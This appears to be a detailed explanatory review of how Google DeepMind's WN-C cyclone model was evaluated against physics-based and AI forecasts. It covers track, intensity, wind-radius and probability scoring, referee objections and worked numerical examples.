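The study tests each measure separately at each lead time. With so many tests, a few will pass the 5% threshold by chance, so a single significant lead time is weaker evidence than an unbroken run of them. The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which storms happened to form in 2023 and 2024, but it can't show how WN-C would perform in a year with very different ocean temperatures or steering winds.

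### Paired and unpaired scoring

A paired evaluation counts a case only if every model in the comparison forecasts an active cyclone at that lead time and that cyclone is also in the best track. All the models are then scored on the same storms at the same times. Adding a model can remove cases for all of them, so each row of the sample table has its own counts, and WN-C's average error can differ slightly from chart to chart.

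The paired tests also follow the NHC's rules on which stages of a storm to score. They include hurricanes, tropical storms, tropical depressions (cyclones with winds below 34 kt), and subtropical storms and depressions, which have some features of cyclones found at higher latitudes. They exclude disturbances that have not yet become cyclones and storms that have turned extratropical, which draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere instead of warm water. Other agencies use different rules. The Met Office, for example, starts verifying a track only when a depression has become a tropical storm.

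To decide whether an ensemble forecasts a storm at all, the authors use the same 30% threshold as for the ensemble mean, which averages only the members that still have the storm. Suppose 20 of 50 members keep a storm alive with winds of 60 kt and the other 30 have it dying out. The ensemble mean is then 60 kt, not the 24 kt that would come from counting those 30 as zero. It estimates how strong the storm will be if it survives, and leaves out the forecast's 60% chance that it won't. If only ten members keep the storm, there is no ensemble mean and the case drops out of the paired test.

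An unpaired evaluation includes those lost cases by covering every forecast and every stage of development. It compares probability maps with what happened. The maps give the chance, at each place, that a cyclone will pass or that winds will exceed 34, 50 or 64 kt. A model is penalized for missing a storm and for predicting one that never formed. Missing wind radii in the records need special treatment in both kinds of evaluation, because a blank may mean either that a storm had no winds of that strength or that nobody recorded them.

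One referee asked for a separate test of cyclogenesis, the formation of new cyclones. The authors declined, arguing that the unpaired tests already cover it indirectly, since a model must predict new storms to get the later probabilities right. They also consider the recorded time and place of formation especially unreliable. They published no direct comparison, but they expect WN-C to do much better than ENS at this task because it learned to reproduce the IBTrACS criteria for when a storm begins, whereas ENS produces too many new storms.

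### US records as the standard

The best tracks used to score the forecasts are estimates. The National Hurricane Center calls its best tracks "representative estimates", which its staff make after each storm from all the available data. Those data often include aircraft measurements in the Atlantic, but in most other basins forecasters estimate a storm's wind speed largely from satellite images.

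Using the US entries for every ocean keeps the definition of intensity consistent, but it means the score for an Indian Ocean cyclone depends on the US military's estimate, even where a regional agency has its own. A referee asked for a discussion of how this affects data quality outside the US basins, and of whether WN-C might wrongly apply patterns from the well-observed Atlantic to the Indian Ocean.

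The authors called the second concern valid. They replied that the atmospheric training data are equally good everywhere, that the storm records for 2023 and 2024 are good enough to use in all basins, and that WN-C's improvement over the other models was consistent across basins.

The consistent improvement is reassuring for tracks, because satellites show the position of most strong storms fairly well. It is weaker evidence for intensity, because WN-C learned from estimates by the same agencies whose estimates were later treated as the truth. If those agencies habitually rate a certain kind of storm 10 kt too high, WN-C can learn to do the same and score better, while a physics-based model that forecasts the real wind will score worse. No test against the same records can detect this. The problem should be smallest in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, where the records are best and where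 WN-C is compared with HAFS.

### Early and late forecasts

A model run that starts from the noon analysis isn't ready in time for the noon forecast, so the National Hurricane Center calls such a model "late." Its forecasters instead take the previous run, which started at 6 a.m., and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and intensity at noon. The result is called an "early" or "interpolated" forecast.

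The main storm tests use early forecasts. Here is how the procedure would apply to the run for Hurricane Milton that starts at midnight.

| Time on 7 October 2024 (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The analysis describes the atmosphere at this moment, and the run starts from it |
| 00:00 to 06:30 | The ECMWF completes the analysis, and WN-C produces its forecast |
| 06:00 | A new forecast cycle begins, with a fresh report of Milton's position and strength |
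| 06:30 | Deadline for the midnight run to be available for the 06:00 cycle |
| 12:00 | The next cycle begins, the first in which forecasters can normally use the midnight run of ENS |

Suppose the midnight run places Milton 20 km too far north at 06:00 and makes its winds 10 kt too weak. The correction moves that position 20 km south, shifts the later positions to match, and strengthens the winds. It also changes the lead times, so a 78-hour forecast from midnight becomes a 72-hour forecast from 06:00. In the main tests, the error of a three-day forecast therefore comes from a model run started three days and six hours before the time being forecast.

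For HAFS, the authors used the official early version from the NHC's files. They applied a similar correction to WN-C, using the storm reports forecasters had in real time rather than the best tracks agencies completed later. They called this procedure "earlification" in the first draft. One referee could not find the word in earlier literature, and they have since mostly replaced it with "interpolation". The ablation tests on the 2023 storms omit this correction, so their errors are not directly comparable with those in the main tests.

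ENS forecasts arrive too late for the 6.5-hour deadline, so forecasters usually work with a run that is 12 hours old. But Alet and colleagues scored ENS as if it were available after six hours, like WN-C. In the study, three-day guidance from ENS therefore comes from a 78-hour forecast, instead of the 84-hour forecast that forecasters would usually use.

Assuming equal delays for both models favours ENS by up to about six hours of lead time. It also makes the comparison easier to interpret, because a difference in error reflects the quality of the forecasts and not how fast each centre delivers them. Forecasters choosing between WeatherNext and ENS in real time would see a somewhat larger gap than the study reports.

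### Correcting GenCast's winds

The formula that the authors adapted to estimate GenCast's winds from central pressure comes from storms in the western North Pacific. In Atkinson and Holliday's original version, it is

V = 6.7 × (1010 − p)^0.644

where V is the maximum wind in knots and p the central pressure in hectopascals. A pressure of 950 hPa gives about 94 kt. The deeper the pressure falls below its surroundings, the stronger the wind.

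A coarse grid smooths out the lowest pressure as well as the highest wind, so the original constants would still leave GenCast's storms too weak. For the cases in the third row of the sample table, the formula with adjusted constants substantially reduced both GenCast's average intensity error and its tendency to forecast winds that were too low.

Referee 3 called the formula dated and suggested a 2017 one by Chavas, Reed and Knaff. The authors said they had no time to fit and test it, and doubted that it would make GenCast or ENS better than HAFS at forecasting intensity. The second reason is stronger, because the study's main claim about intensity is that WN-C beats HAFS. A better formula for GenCast would affect that claim only if it made GenCast more accurate than HAFS.

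### Comparing an average with a single forecast

Referee 1 also objected to comparing the mean of 50 WN-C intensity forecasts with a single HAFS forecast, because averaging reduces error even if the individual forecasts are no better. The referee asked the authors either to score individual WN-C forecasts against the single forecasts, or to compare ensemble means only with one another and explain why the ensemble mean is the right choice for forecasters.

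In an idealised case, averaging a 50-member ensemble cuts the typical error by 29% compared with using a single member. Suppose the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, so that the true wind behaves like one more member, and the members have standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square difference between one member and the truth is then √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, because both vary. For the mean of all 50 members it is √(1 + 1/50) × σ, or 1.01σ. Real ensembles gain less when their members share the same mistakes, and HAFS is not a randomly chosen member of WN-C. The 29% is therefore not an estimate of the advantage that averaging alone gives WN-C over HAFS, though that advantage could be large enough to matter.

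In the *Peer Review File*, the authors reply that they "show both individual member and ensemble-mean comparisons" in the supplement. The published Supplementary Information contains no comparison with individual members. In it, the authors accept that ensemble means have a systematic advantage over single forecasts, but defend the comparison by arguing that forecasters routinely use ensemble means as guidance and that the NHC scores them alongside single forecasts in its own reports. They add that their probability tests compare whole ensembles with each other.

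The objection doesn't affect the main result for tracks, because ENS is also an ensemble of 50 and the study uses its mean. The same is true of GenCast. It does affect the comparisons with HAFS, HWRF, HMON and HRES, including the main results for intensity and storm size. The probability tests compare whole ensembles, so they can't be used for those models, which have no ensemble to compare.

Whether to score the mean of WN-C's forecasts depends on what the comparison is for. A forecaster wants to know which available guidance has the smaller error, so for that purpose the mean is the right thing to score. WN-C needs little enough computing to produce 50 forecasts, which is usually impractical for a 2 km regional model, so averaging is a real benefit of the method. A scientist may instead want to know whether one run of WN-C predicts a storm's strength better than one run of HAFS. The study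 does not answer this, although the researchers had the forecasts needed to do so.

### Models that miss storms

In the second round of review, Referee 3 argued that paired scoring favours "cautious" models, which miss many storms but forecast the remaining ones well. The referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of real storms it predicted.

Suppose one model predicts a storm in 60 of 100 cases and another predicts one in all 100. The paired test scores both models on the same 60 cases, so neither is scored on an easier set of storms. But it doesn't penalize the first model for missing the other 40 storms or reward the second for predicting them. If those 40 were harder to forecast, both models will also look more accurate than they are.

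The authors agreed that paired scores alone could favour overcautious models, but pointed out that missed storms lower a model's score in their unpaired tests. Those tests use relative economic value, which measures how much a forecast saves someone who must decide whether to pay for protection. They declined to add hit rates because regional models such as HAFS aren't always run for every storm, and a storm with no run would look like a miss.

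This is a good answer for ENS, which is compared with WN-C in the unpaired tests on both track and wind probabilities, and for GenCast on tracks. It doesn't cover HAFS, which isn't in those tests, so the comparison with the main alternative to WN-C for intensity uses only paired cases. The stated reason for leaving out hit rates also applies only to the regional models. ENS, GenCast and WN-C all forecast the whole globe, so a table of how often each predicted the storms of 2023 and 2024 would have been fair to all three.

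## Errors in position, wind speed and storm size

In the paired tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, WN-C's ensemble mean had a lower average track error than all seven physics-based models at every lead time. It was also more accurate than all of them on wind radii, and on intensity at "almost all" lead times. Google DeepMind reports that WN-C's three-day forecasts have an average error of around 100 km in position and around 11 kt in wind speed.

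### How the errors are calculated

The study measures intensity errors with the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of sign. If one forecast of a storm's wind is 15 kt too high, another is exactly right and a third is 15 kt too low, the MAE is (15 + 0 + 15) / 3 = 10 kt. The bias, which is the average with the signs kept, is zero. If all three forecasts were 10 kt too low, the MAE would still be 10 kt, but the bias would be −10 kt. A forecaster could correct those three forecasts by adding 10 kt to each, but no fixed correction would reduce the MAE in the first example.

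Track error is a distance, so it doesn't show whether the storm was ahead of its forecast position, behind it or off to one side. A storm 100 km behind its forecast position reaches the coast late, while one 100 km to the side may hit a different city.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) defines the error in storm size as the average absolute difference between the forecast and actual wind radii across the storm's four quadrants. Suppose 34 kt winds reach 200 km to the north-east, 180 km to the south-east, 90 km to the south-west and 120 km to the north-west, and the forecast gives 180, 200, 100 and 110 km. The errors are 20, 20, 10 and 10 km, so the average error is 15 km, even though the average radius is the same in both. The radii are measured from the storm's own centre, so a forecast can get the size right even if it puts the storm in the wrong place.

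Alet and colleagues score the ensemble mean, though they point out that the median is strictly the best choice for minimizing MAE.

### How the physics-based models rank

The supplement compares WN-C with the three global physics-based models in one set of charts and with the four regional ones in another. The table gives the order within each group, as far as the study describes it.

| Quantity | Global models | Regional models |
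|---|---|---|
| Track | ENS slightly better than GEFS at all lead times, and better than HRES from 3.5 days | Both versions of HAFS better than HWRF and HMON, especially HAFS-A |
| Intensity | ENS better than GEFS at all lead times and similar to HRES | HAFS-A, HAFS-B and HMON similar |
| 34 kt radii | GEFS and ENS marginally better than HRES | HAFS-A and HAFS-B similar, and better than HMON |
| 50 kt radii | GEFS slightly better than ENS and HRES | HAFS-A and HAFS-B similar, and better than HMON |
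| 64 kt radii | All three about equal | HAFS-A and HAFS-B similar, better than HMON, and better than HWRF at longer lead times |

All these rankings cover only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, at lead times of up to five days, even though GEFS and HRES forecast the whole globe.

ENS is the only physics-based model that the study compares with WN-C in every basin. The main charts cover only the two US-monitored basins through day five, when the comparison with HAFS ends, and all basins after that.

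### Track

The figure of around 100 km comes from a Google DeepMind chart of three-day errors in each year from 2023 to 2025, in which ENS has a clearly larger error. The company doesn't say which basins the chart covers. The figure is also an average, so some individual errors could be much larger. For example, nine forecasts with errors of 60 km and one with an error of 460 km would average 100 km.

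Alet and colleagues separately compared the two models across all basins in 2023 and 2024. When the average error of ENS reached 300 km, WN-C's was about 100 km, or a third, smaller. This comparison used late forecasts, without the correction to the storm's latest observed position, so its distances aren't exactly comparable with those in the main charts.

The global models' track errors fit the usual explanation that track forecasts don't need fine detail. GEFS has a coarser grid and fewer members than ENS, but its track error is only slightly larger. The two also start from different analyses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid. Still, if fine detail were essential, GEFS and WN-C, which has a 28 km grid, should both have done much worse.

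The authors describe global ensembles as the most skilful models for track, although the regional models have the finest grids in the study. WN-C had lower track errors than HAFS, a regional model, at all lead times, according to the supplement. One referee had concluded that WN-C was not significantly more accurate than HAFS on tracks, because the authors had written that it was significantly more accurate on intensity and wind radii. The authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had mentioned HAFS only for the quantities on which it had previously been the best model.

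The study attributes HAFS's less accurate track forecasts to its nested grids, formulas tuned for intensity and lack of an ensemble, but includes no experiment that separates these causes.

Comparing ENS with HRES helps to show the effect of averaging, because for almost all of this sample the two models differed mainly in the number of forecasts they made. ENS had the lower track error only from 3.5 days onwards. Members of an ensemble stay close together in the first days of a forecast, so averaging them helps little until they have spread out. If HAFS also trails ENS at one or two days, the nested grids or the tuning are therefore a more likely cause than averaging.

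The clue is not conclusive because the sample shrinks sharply between days three and four, and some of the change in order may come from the different mix of storms.

### Intensity

WN-C's errors in forecasting a storm's track were almost unrelated to its errors in forecasting the storm's wind speed. At a referee's request, the authors calculated the correlation between the two at one, three, five and seven days. It lay between −0.12 and 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

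WN-C had lower intensity errors than the global and regional models at almost all lead times. The study doesn't identify the exceptions. WN-C's three-day intensity error was around 11 kt in a Google DeepMind chart that compares it with HWRF for 2023 to 2025.

An error of 11 kt can put a hurricane in the wrong category. Category 2 covers winds from 83 to 95 kt. If a storm has winds of 90 kt, a forecast 11 kt too low would put it in Category 1, and one 11 kt too high in Category 3.

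The supplement also gives the size of WN-C's advantage over HWRF in the North Atlantic and East Pacific. Where HWRF's average error is 15 kt, WN-C's is 4 kt lower. The study gives no such figure for HAFS, the more demanding comparison, so the 4 kt is not a measure of WN-C's lead over the best physics-based model.

The mean of the 50 ENS forecasts predicted intensity about as well as the single HRES forecast. Both models tend to forecast winds that are too weak, and averaging forecasts that are all too low doesn't correct this. WN-C's errors are much less one-sided, so averaging can reduce them more. The similar scores of ENS and HRES therefore don't rebut the referee's objection to comparing WN-C's ensemble mean with a single HAFS forecast.

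### Why coarse models make the wind too weak

A grid point in a global model represents the average conditions around it. For example, if a 28 km line crosses a hurricane's eyewall, and the wind blows at 120 kt along 10 km and 70 kt along the other 18 km, the average is (10 × 120 + 18 × 70) / 28, or about 88 kt. A tracker that takes the strongest wind in the model's wind field will report 88 kt and miss the 120 kt wind that would do the most damage.

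AI weather models get this problem from their training data. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, notes that most were trained on the ERA5 archive, in which tropical cyclones are too weak.

The training method can further weaken the storms in a forecast. Maier-Gerber and colleagues give this as a reason for the low winds in the single-forecast version of AIFS, the ECMWF's AI weather model. Developers train such a model to keep its average error small. If the eyewall might be in either of two places, the model can do this by forecasting moderate winds in both rather than strong winds in one.

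WN-C also receives coarse maps, but it estimates the best-track wind speed from all the weather variables together, so the low surface winds on those maps don't limit its forecast.

In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), from the University of Cambridge and the ECMWF, provide a check from outside Google. They scored forecasts for 70 storms from 2025, including forecasts from the live version of WN-C, under the name FNV3, and from their own correction to AIFS. The table gives their results in knots, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. The NHC issues official forecasts only for the two US-monitored basins.

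| Forecast | MAE, all basins | Bias, all basins | MAE, two US-monitored basins | Bias, two US-monitored basins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, uncorrected | 28.9 | −28.8 | 35.3 | −35.3 |
| AIFS-TC (AIFS with the correction) | 10.8 | −1.9 | 11.0 | −3.2 |
| FNV3 (live WN-C) | 10.2 | −4.2 | 10.7 | −4.5 |
| NHC official forecast | – | – | 10.7 | +0.6 |

For uncorrected AIFS, the bias is almost as large as the MAE, so nearly all of its error came from forecasting winds that were too low. The NHC's errors were about evenly balanced between too high and too low. WN-C avoided most of the low bias. The older tracker, used for much of that season, may have caused some of the remaining bias, because its replacement noticeably improved intensity forecasts.

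These errors combine short and long lead times, so they are not directly comparable with the 11 kt figure for three days. The AI forecasts are also late forecasts, which puts the NHC's forecasters at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

AIFS-TC helps show whether WN-C had to learn weather and storms together. Alet and colleagues had argued that a separate intensity model would have too few storms to learn from. For AIFS-TC, Allen and colleagues left the weather model unchanged and trained a separate correction using only storms from 2016 to 2024. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the correction from decision trees and small neural networks in a few hours, under one scientist's direction. AIFS-TC's average error was not statistically different from WN-C's.

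The result considerably weakens the case that joint training is necessary for accurate intensity forecasts. *TCBench* similarly found that well-designed corrections could make an inaccurate AI model perform as well as much more sophisticated ones, or even better.

But AIFS-TC is not quite a direct test of this question, because it starts from a different weather model and also uses the storm's observed strength at the start of the forecast, which probably helps most at short lead times. With only 70 storms, a real difference of half a knot could easily go undetected. AIFS-TC predicts only wind speed and central pressure, so it provides no evidence about storm size.

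### Wind radii

WN-C forecast the radii of 34, 50 and 64 kt winds in the North Atlantic and East Pacific with lower errors than ENS, GEFS and HRES. Its errors for all three radii were also lower than those of HAFS-A, HAFS-B, HWRF and HMON at all lead times up to five days. Google DeepMind gives round figures for track and intensity errors, but not for errors in these radii.

The most important comparison here is with HAFS, which the authors consider the previous best model for wind radii. As with intensity, they compare HAFS's single forecast with the average of WN-C's 50 forecasts.

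The result also depends on the final version of the tracker, which no longer blurs the radii. Alet and colleagues report that the September 2025 upgrade brought "very large gains on wind radii", compared with noticeable gains on intensity. All the tests on 2023 and 2024 use the upgraded tracker.

Rasp and colleagues compared Google's next model, WeatherNext 3, with WeatherNext 2 on 2024 storms from all basins. WeatherNext 2 is almost the same as WN-C and about as accurate. WeatherNext 3's ensemble mean was slightly but consistently more accurate for track and intensity. For the radii of 34 kt winds, the gains were larger between one and three days ahead.

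### Blank wind radii in the records

A blank wind radius in the best track can mean zero or a missing value, and the storm's maximum wind often shows which. If the maximum was 54 kt, a blank for the 64 kt radius must mean zero, but a blank for the 34 kt radius means the value is missing. About 1–2% of wind radii are missing in this way, according to the authors' reply to the referees.

In the first draft, the researchers skipped every blank. During revision, they described two better ways to handle them and showed the referees results from both.

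One method is to enter a wind radius of zero when the storm's maximum wind is below the threshold, and to leave out only values that are really missing. A forecast for a weak storm then counts towards the score for 64 kt winds, and a model that correctly predicts no such winds has an error of zero.

The other method, which the NHC uses, scores a radius only if the storm's maximum wind exceeded the threshold both in the record and in every model's forecast. An ensemble's mean includes only the members above the threshold. The test then measures how well a model predicts the extent of hurricane-force winds when they occur.

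Whether the ensemble mean counts weaker members as zeros or leaves them out can change the error a great deal. Suppose 64 kt winds reach 40 km to the north-east of a hurricane's centre. In 30 of 50 members the storm is a hurricane, and its 64 kt winds reach an average of 45 km in that direction. In the other 20 it is weaker. If the weaker members count as zeros, the ensemble mean is 27 km and the error is 13 km. If they are left out, the mean is 45 km and the error is 5 km.

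It also changes the number of cases. These are the counts from the authors' reply, for a comparison of WN-C with ENS and HAFS.

| Method | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros included, any threshold | 743 | 406 | 226 |
| Only winds above 34 kt | 695 | 386 | 201 |
| Only winds above 50 kt | 410 | 238 | 110 |
| Only winds above 64 kt | 247 | 127 | 65 |

At 64 kt, the NHC's method removes about two thirds of the cases, while the 34 kt threshold keeps far more. According to the study, the researchers decided to use this method, and to show 34 kt winds instead of 64 kt winds in the main paper, before they saw the results.

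The supplement's comparisons with the seven physics-based models appear to include radii of zero. They have as many cases for 64 kt winds as for track, 720 at day one with the global models and 718 with the regional ones, and many of those storms can't have been hurricanes. Their 64 kt errors therefore reflect intensity as well as size. A model that makes a hurricane too weak may predict no 64 kt winds at all, and its error is then the whole radius. This probably accounts for some of WN-C's advantage over the global models. It may also explain why ENS, GEFS and HRES score about the same at 64 kt, since all three tend to make storms too weak.

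The authors acknowledged one exception to WN-C's lead on storm size. They wrote that WN-C outperformed the other models in the unpaired tests and "in all except one day for paired", but didn't specify the day, threshold, method or rival model. The published supplement mentions no exception for wind radii. Both statements can be true, because the supplement's comparisons stop at five days and cover two basins, whereas the charts in the reply run to seven days and include storms from other oceans after day five. An exception on one day among so many comparisons hardly affects the overall result.

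In the unpaired tests, which score maps instead of individual storms, a missing radius leaves part of the map uncertain. The researchers exclude the affected quadrant from the score out to 1,500 km for 34 kt winds, 750 km for 50 kt and 600 km for 64 kt. Each distance is slightly greater than the largest radius recorded for that wind speed since 1980. They still score any place in the excluded area where another recorded radius confirms that the wind exceeded the threshold.

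### The radius of maximum wind

WN-C also predicts the radius of maximum wind, the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds, but the paper has no results for it. Referee 5 asked for some because this radius helps forecasters anticipate the storm surge and judge where winds will be most extreme at landfall. The referee added that even high-resolution models such as HAFS struggle to predict it.

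The researchers gave three reasons for leaving this radius out. The best tracks contain far fewer values for it than for the other wind radii. They and the referee also had doubts about the accuracy of those values. The referee pointed out that the NHC began to check them after each Atlantic season only in 2021. Most of WN-C's training data are older than that. Finally, the official early version of HAFS, which the study uses, doesn't include this radius.

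The researchers ran a check for the referees on storms from 2023 and 2024. To include HAFS, they used its late forecasts, which contain the radius, and applied the same correction as for WN-C. In this check, WN-C had a lower error than HAFS and ENS at all lead times.

The researchers still declined to include the result in the paper. Their supplement mentions "significant improvements" in internal tests but says the small number of observations limits the statistical significance of any conclusion. The result is encouraging but much less secure than those for the 34, 50 and 64 kt radii. The referee had suggested testing Atlantic storms alone, whose records for 2023 and 2024 are probably more reliable, but the researchers reported no separate result for them.

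## Probability forecasts, rapid intensification and 1,000-member ensembles

The average errors of WN-C's ensemble mean measure how accurate its best guess is, but people who must act on a forecast also need to know how likely other outcomes are. Suppose the ensemble mean puts a hurricane's track 150 km south of a town, and hurricane-force winds reach the town in 10 of the 50 members. Although the best guess is that the town escapes those winds, the 20% chance that they reach it may be enough for a hospital there to move its patients.

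Probabilities also show how widely each hazard extends. In the study's example forecast for Hurricane Milton, only a narrow region had a notable chance of hurricane-force winds, while the area at risk of tropical-storm-force winds covered all of Florida, as a referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File*.

One outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecast gives a town a 20% chance of hurricane winds and the winds arrive, the 20% may still have been correct. Testers need many cases, and they need to measure calibration and accuracy separately. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened. A forecaster who always gives each town its long-term average chance of a hurricane is well calibrated but can't tell which town to evacuate this week.

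### Scoring an ensemble's wind speeds

The study scores ensemble forecasts of wind speed, central pressure and wind radii with the CRPS. For a forecast distribution F and an observed value y, the definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

For wind speed, F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind will be z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 0 for speeds below the observed wind y and 1 otherwise, which is what F would be if the forecast had been certain and correct. The score is the squared difference between the two, integrated over all speeds. It is in knots, and lower is better.

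For an ensemble with N members, the study uses a version called the fair CRPS:

fair CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N(N − 1))) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The second sum runs over all pairs of members and counts each pair in both orders. The score is the members' average distance from the truth minus half their average distance from one another. The same formula, with N = 2, scores WN-C's two predictions during training.

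Suppose three members forecast winds of 90, 100 and 120 kt and the observed wind is 110 kt. Their errors are 20, 10 and 10 kt, an average of 13.3 kt. The differences between pairs of members are 10, 20 and 30 kt, an average of 20 kt. The fair CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, or 13.3 − 10 = 3.3 kt.

If the members had instead forecast 102, 103 and 105 kt, the ensemble mean would still be 103.3 kt, with the same error. But the fair CRPS would rise to 5.7 kt, because the forecasts would be close together and their range wouldn't include the true value.

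The integral gives 6.7 kt for the original three members, twice the fair score, because it penalizes small ensembles for sampling only crudely the outcomes the model can produce. The fair version estimates the score the same model would get with an unlimited number of members. Alet and colleagues need this correction for storms because the number of members in which the storm still exists varies between forecasts.

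The correction assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. WN-C breaks that assumption by taking almost equal numbers from four trained copies, so Alet and colleagues used the uncorrected score in their 2025 preprint. The choice makes little difference to a full ensemble, since with 50 members it changes the second term of the formula by only 2%.

The CRPS is a strictly proper score, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result only by giving the probabilities they believe.

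### Positions, spread and reliability

A position has two coordinates, so the CRPS can't score it directly. The study uses a generalization called the energy score, which replaces differences between numbers with distances between points:

ES(F, y) = E‖x − y‖ − ½ E‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two positions drawn from the forecast, y is the observed position, and E means the average. If the members lie on average 80 km from the observed position and 90 km from one another, the energy score is 80 − 45 = 35 km.

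The energy score, like the ensemble mean, is calculated only when at least 30% of the members still have the storm, so it doesn't measure whether a model gives the storm the right chance of surviving.

Both scores combine accuracy and calibration. Alet and colleagues use the spread/skill ratio to examine calibration alone. The spread is the square root of the members' average variance around the ensemble mean, and the skill is the root-mean-square error of that mean. If the spread in position is 80 km and the error is 100 km, the ratio is 0.8. The ensemble is then overconfident, because its members are closer together than their accuracy justifies. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble is underconfident.

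A spread/skill ratio of 1 suggests good calibration but doesn't prove it, because opposite faults can cancel. For example, an ensemble might be overconfident about storms that turn and underconfident about storms that keep going straight. When Referee 1 found the passages on the energy score and the spread/skill ratio repetitive, the authors replied that the ratio measures calibration over the whole test, while the energy score measures it forecast by forecast. That is a good reason to report both, although the energy score also depends on accuracy, so if two models are perfectly calibrated, the one with smaller errors gets the better score.

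Reliability is the most direct check on a stated probability. When a reliable model gives a 30% chance of 34 kt winds, those winds should occur about 30% of the time. The researchers sort forecasts into bins 10 percentage points wide and count how often the event occurred in each bin. They plot each bin at the average probability of its forecasts, not at its midpoint. For a rare event such as rapid intensification, forecasts of 24% are more common than forecasts of 28%, so the average of the 20–30% bin is below 25%.

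### How WN-C compared with ENS and GenCast

WN-C improved on ENS in the energy score for position and in the CRPS for maximum wind and all three wind radii. It also improved on GenCast in the same measures for position and maximum wind, but GenCast doesn't forecast wind radii. The authors told a referee that WN-C was "comprehensively better" at forecasting track, intensity, structure and rapid intensification than every other model they tested.

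The supplement gives CRPS results for general weather in 2023. WN-C beat ENS on 99.2% of the combinations of weather variable, height and lead time, by an average of 10.8%. It beat GenCast on 99.8% of a larger set, by an average of 7.3%. On the smaller set used for ENS, WN-C's average advantage over GenCast was 6.5%. GenCast had been weak compared with ENS at short lead times, but WN-C is not. These results cover the whole globe, and cyclones occupy very little of it, so the percentages don't apply to storm forecasts.

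The evidence on calibration is more mixed. Referee 5 noticed that in the first draft the authors called WN-C's track calibration similar to that of ENS, then implied in the next sentence that it was better. They reworded the passage. In the supplement, they make the firmer claim that WN-C's track probabilities were more reliable than those of both ENS and GenCast, and that its wind probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS.

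A model can have a similar spread/skill ratio to another and still give more reliable track probabilities. The ratio uses only the positions of storms that exist in both the forecast and the record, while the reliability of track probabilities also depends on false alarms. The authors say that ENS produces too many new storms, which would make its track probabilities too high in places without affecting how its members spread around a real storm.

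The weather-only model in the preprint was also well calibrated for general weather. Its spread/skill ratio stayed close to 1 at all lead times for the variables shown, while GenCast's was slightly worse over the first five to seven days.

### Rapid intensification

A storm undergoes rapid intensification when its maximum wind rises by at least 30 kt within 24 hours. Rapid intensification is dangerous near land because people on the coast who have prepared for a weak hurricane may face a major one a day later.

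An ensemble mean can hide the risk of rapid intensification. Suppose a storm strengthens by 40 kt in 12 of 50 members and by 10 kt in the other 38. The mean increase is about 17 kt, well below the threshold, although 24% of the members predict rapid intensification.

Turning that share into a yes-or-no forecast requires a threshold, the minimum share of members that counts as a "yes". A share of 24% is a "yes" with a threshold of 10% but a "no" with a threshold of 40%. The choice of threshold affects two measures. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real events that the model predicted. Precision, which meteorologists call the success rate, is the share of "yes" forecasts that came true.

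The table shows an invented example with 200 forecasts, 20 of which preceded rapid intensification.

| Threshold | "Yes" forecasts | Correct "yes" forecasts | Detection rate | Precision | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of members | 30 | 15 | 75% | 50% | 43% |
| 40% of members | 10 | 8 | 40% | 80% | 36% |

The critical success index counts both kinds of mistake. It divides the number of correct "yes" forecasts by the total of correct "yes" forecasts, missed events and false alarms. In the first row, that is 15 / (15 + 5 + 15).

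Lowering the probability threshold for predicting rapid intensification catches more events but raises more false alarms. An ensemble therefore gives a curve of detection rate against precision, with one point for each threshold. A single forecast from a regional model either predicts rapid intensification or doesn't, so it gives only one point. The fair comparison is between their precision at the same detection rate.

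On that basis, WN-C was better than leading operational models in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, according to the *Peer Review File*. Referee 5 had found the improvement over the high-resolution physics-based models difficult to see in the draft's chart, and the authors responded that WN-C "often achieves a better precision for the same level of recall". The referee also suggested plotting fewer thresholds, but the authors kept them all because they didn't want to appear to have picked favourable ones.

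Referee 3 had evaluated the model's live forecasts in separate research and found its probability forecasts of intensity and rapid intensification better than those of existing models. The referee also noted that no equivalent global product existed. The lack of an alternative matters most for countries outside the two US-monitored basins, although the published comparison with operational models doesn't cover their storms.

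The rapid intensification test covers only the first 24 hours of each forecast, following the NHC's procedure. The draft implied that nobody could evaluate rapid intensification at longer lead times. Referee 5 objected that meteorologists can and do, and the authors changed the wording but kept the limit. The test therefore doesn't show how well WN-C can predict rapid intensification, for example, three days ahead, which is the kind of warning a large evacuation needs.

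### The chance of damaging wind at one place

Most people need to know the chance of dangerous wind where they are, not the position of the storm's centre. An ensemble gives that chance as the share of its members with such wind at that location. For the storm's path, the preprint gives the share of members with a storm centre in each 1° cell of the map.

The researchers calculate each probability both for a single moment, such as noon on Friday (instantaneous), and for the whole period up to that moment (cumulative). The cumulative probability suits someone who wants to know whether the wind will arrive at all. A storm moving at 30 km/h travels 180 km between two of WN-C's six-hour steps, so counting only at each step could miss towns in between. The researchers therefore interpolate between the steps when they calculate cumulative wind probabilities.

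The study measures these forecasts' relative economic value to someone deciding whether to pay for protection. Suppose a port can secure its cranes for $10,000, and loses $100,000 if hurricane-force winds arrive when they are unsecured. The cost-loss ratio is $10,000 divided by $100,000, or 0.1. Suppose also that such winds arrive five times over 100 forecasts.

| Strategy | Times the port pays for protection | Times the wind strikes unsecured cranes | Total expense |
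|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Never protect | 0 | 5 | $500,000 |
| Follow the model | 10 | 1 | $200,000 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 5 | 0 | $50,000 |

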